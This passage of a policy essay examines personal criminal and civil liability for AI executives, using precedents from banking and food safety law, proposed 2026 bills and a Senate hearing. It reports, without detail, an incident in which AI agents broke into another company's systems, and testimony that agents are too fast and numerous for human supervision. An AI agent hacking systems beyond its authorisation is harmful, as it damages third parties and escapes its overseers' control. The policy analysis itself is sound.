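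One of the few fines followed a technology failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and locked many customers out. Two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not checking properly that a supplier was ready. His case shows that a regulator can trace a complicated technical failure to one manager's decisions. However, his fine came five years after the failure and was about a six-hundredth of the bank's.

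When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behavior. This is rather weak evidence, because the firms were describing themselves to their own regulator and there was no comparison group. It is easier to believe the claim that managers began to keep better records of who decides what, since they would need those records to defend themselves.

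### Guilty without intent

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. Inspectors found signs of rats in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to him. He asked his staff what they were doing about it and decided there was nothing more he could usefully do. When inspectors returned in 1972, they found more rats, and the government prosecuted him along with the company.

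In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, an executive who had been fined $250 for breaking a food safety law. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended to break the law or took part in storing the food. They only had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

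Later penalties under the same doctrine were heavier. The two men who ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months in prison. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The government barred them from federal health programs for 12 years, although an appeals court told it to justify the length. Bank regulators have also used such bans, and in 2020 Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from the industry and a $17.5 million penalty.

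The Park doctrine would suit AI developers in one way, because a chief executive can't escape liability under it by staying ignorant. But it rests on particular statutes, chiefly the one on food and drugs, and courts don't apply it to crimes in general. It also seems fairest where the precautions are well known, as they are for keeping rats out of a warehouse. An AI executive might do everything the experts recommended and still have agents that break into other people's computers. He could then argue that he was powerless to prevent it, and a court would have to decide whether he could have avoided the danger by not running the agents at all.

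Bans would be harder to enforce in AI than in banking. Bankers need a regulator's permission to hold certain jobs, and the regulator can withdraw it, but nobody needs permission to run an AI company. Even if banned, a founder with billions of dollars could keep his influence as an investor or an unofficial adviser.

### Bankers and their wives' money

*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, tests the central claim that managers take fewer risks when they can personally lose more. It studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. If a national bank failed, its shareholders, who always included its president, could owe its creditors extra money.

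How much a bank president could lose depended partly on when he had married. Under the old law, most of a wife's property other than land became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. In the mid-nineteenth century, the New England states passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. Two presidents running similar banks in the same state and year could therefore have quite different amounts at risk if one had married before the change and the other after it.

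Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The difference was greatest where the wife was rich relative to her husband and the law therefore protected the most money. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no evidence that the protected bankers' extra risks brought more investment to their counties.

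This is better evidence than the studies of bank pay before the 2008 crisis, because the difference in exposure came from a change in the law rather than from a board's decision about its chief executive's pay. The comparison is still imperfect, because men who married after the change were generally younger, and a more reckless man might be more likely to marry a rich woman once the law protected her fortune. The result also concerns losses that bankers understood well, since failed loans were an ordinary part of their business. A family fortune was a meaningful sum relative to a small-town bank's losses, whereas even a founder's $20 billion would be only a thousandth of the harm from a $20 trillion catastrophe.

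Extra liability for shareholders seems to work too, at least in banking. Under double liability, which most American banks had until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter, Arthur Korteweg and Peter Koudijs compared about 4,200 banks in neighboring states with different liability rules during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks with double liability. If the shareholders of the $500 billion developer could lose twice the value of their shares, the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept for a $100 billion gain would fall from about 17% to 9%, which is a real improvement but still far above society's limit of about 0.5%.

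### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two bills in Congress could send people in the AI industry to prison. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on October 1, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

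Murphy claims that the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". But the duties MeriTalk describes fall on "operators" and "developers", and a developer is normally a company. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley also wrote of charging companies and users when he outlined the plan. Federal criminal statutes usually cover individuals as well as corporations, so prosecutors could probably charge an executive who had personally approved a dangerous test, and he would be in most danger if he had left evidence of what he knew. However, these provisions don't make a chief executive guilty because of his position, whereas the food and drug law did with Park.

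"Had reason to know" is still much easier to prove than intent, especially since the Hugging Face breach. The two sides would argue over whether the safeguards were reasonable. Juries already decide that question in negligence cases, but here a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill on September 23. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its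 staff and rules in place. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter.

In early September, Senator Sanders's office announced that the bill would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compared the prison term to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the bill as introduced as covering certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, who recklessly violate the law. The company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation.

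Building the system would be an offense whether or not it had hurt anyone, so the threat of punishment would apply before anyone had died. The charter would also create something that could be revoked, which an industry ban requires.

It can be hard to know what counts as a violation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI systems already in use have traits the bill would ban. Developers also can't always tell before training whether a system will beat people at most tasks. The recklessness test would protect an executive who had good reason to think the system would not. The pause is clearer, because a company can count computing operations beforehand. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's liability bill starts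 at 10²⁶.

A third bill, the Frontier Act, was introduced in the House in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a refusal would be easier to prove than the conduct the other two bills would punish, because an executive who defies a written order can hardly claim not to have known about it.

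None of these bills was close to becoming law. On November 9, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the Hawley–Murphy bill passed, and Tom's Guide described the Sanders–Casar bill as in committee. As of December, both have only weeks left, because bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The incoming Democratic majority may be more receptive, but Trump can still veto any bill it passes.

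### The Senate hearing of September 30

Hawley chaired a hearing the day before he announced his bill. He argued there that AI agents are products, and that a company that makes them recklessly should be held responsible if they crash an emergency room or leave a bank unable to give people their money, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

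Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit it. He preferred strict liability for developers. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply it to deaths and serious injuries from AI cyberattacks. The company would pay for such harm regardless of intent, while prison would be reserved for people with a guilty mind. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a panel for congressional staff two weeks later cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something illegal, although some statutes accept recklessness.

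Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that people often can't supervise AI agents in detail because the agents are so fast and numerous, and that companies rely on other AI systems to do it. This matters for individual guilt because an executive may not be able to know what a thousand agents did on a given night, but he does know whether he approved a test with weak monitoring.

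Most of the other Republicans worried more about falling behind China. A threat of prison in one country could send researchers or investment to another. The two bills differ here, since Hawley's punishes missing safeguards and Sanders's stops the work. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dismissed the "morally binding" accord that companies had signed at the White House the day before, because they could stop feeling bound by it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

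### Silence, scapegoats and optimists

Like heavy damages, the threat of prison gives an executive a reason to hide an accident. Staff may also stop writing down their doubts or sharing them with him, because evidence that he knew about them could convict him. The law can respond by treating concealment as a worse offense than the accident. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of hiding a data breach from federal investigators, and he received probation. He would not have faced that charge if he had reported the breach.

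Sullivan's case also supports the complaint that punishment falls on subordinates. Uber's chief executive at the time reportedly knew about the breach but faced no charges. At TSB, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the chief information officer, not the chief executive. Prosecutors tend to find the best evidence against people close to the event, and the person at the top may only have set a deadline that left no time for testing. Naming the responsible person in advance helps. If only the chief executive can sign off on a model's release, they can't easily blame the head of safety afterwards.

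Harsh penalties could also change who takes the job. Suppose running a developer pays $50 million more than a candidate's best alternative, and he would pay $500 million to avoid the punishment for a catastrophe. If he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the expected punishment is as bad as losing $100 million, so he declines. A candidate who puts the chance at 1% sees it as equivalent to losing $5 million, and accepts. If the true figure is 20%, the penalty has kept out the candidate who judged the risk correctly. The penalty works better if it depends on conduct that a careful person can control, such as running tests and reporting the results truthfully, because he can then take the job without risking prison for an outcome he can't control.

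### Punishing the breach or the disaster

Prison has an advantage over damages when a harm costs more than a company can pay, because an executive with no money left can still lose his liberty. Shavell argued in 1985 that this is a reason to use prison where people can't pay for the harm they do. But a 20-year maximum sentence also limits what an executive can lose, and an unlikely punishment does little to deter someone who stands to make a fortune.

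Take a founder who owns $20 billion of the $500 billion developer, and the $10 billion precaution that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. After allowing for the lower risk to his shares, the precaution costs him $184 million. Here is how much different penalties would add to its value for him:

| Penalty | Value of the precaution in avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Clawback of $280 million after a catastrophe | $2.5 million |
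| Prison after a catastrophe, if he dreads it as much as death ($10 billion) | $90 million |
| Prison for skipping the precaution, if he would pay $1 billion to avoid it and has a 20% chance of conviction | $200 million |

Only the third would persuade him, even though its sentence is much milder. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the first two would be worth nothing, because prison can't add to a death he would suffer anyway, but the third would be worth just as much.

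Personal penalties imposed after harm occurs are most useful for accidents that a company survives, such as break-ins and botched releases. These happen often enough for executives to expect one, and clawbacks, bans and short prison terms can hurt them far more than their share of the company's fine. The penalties also add some deterrence against harms that would bankrupt the developer but leave the courts working, mainly for hired executives with modest shareholdings. To deter anything worse, penalties have to target offenses that investigators can discover beforehand, such as a false certificate, a skipped test or a model trained in defiance of an order.

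Discovering it requires people with access, and two other witnesses at the hearing proposed ways to provide that. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Without such access, a founder might put his chance of conviction at 2% instead of 20%, and the last penalty in the table would be worth only $20 million. The law must also specify the right precaution, and nobody can yet say which tests would make a much more capable system safe.
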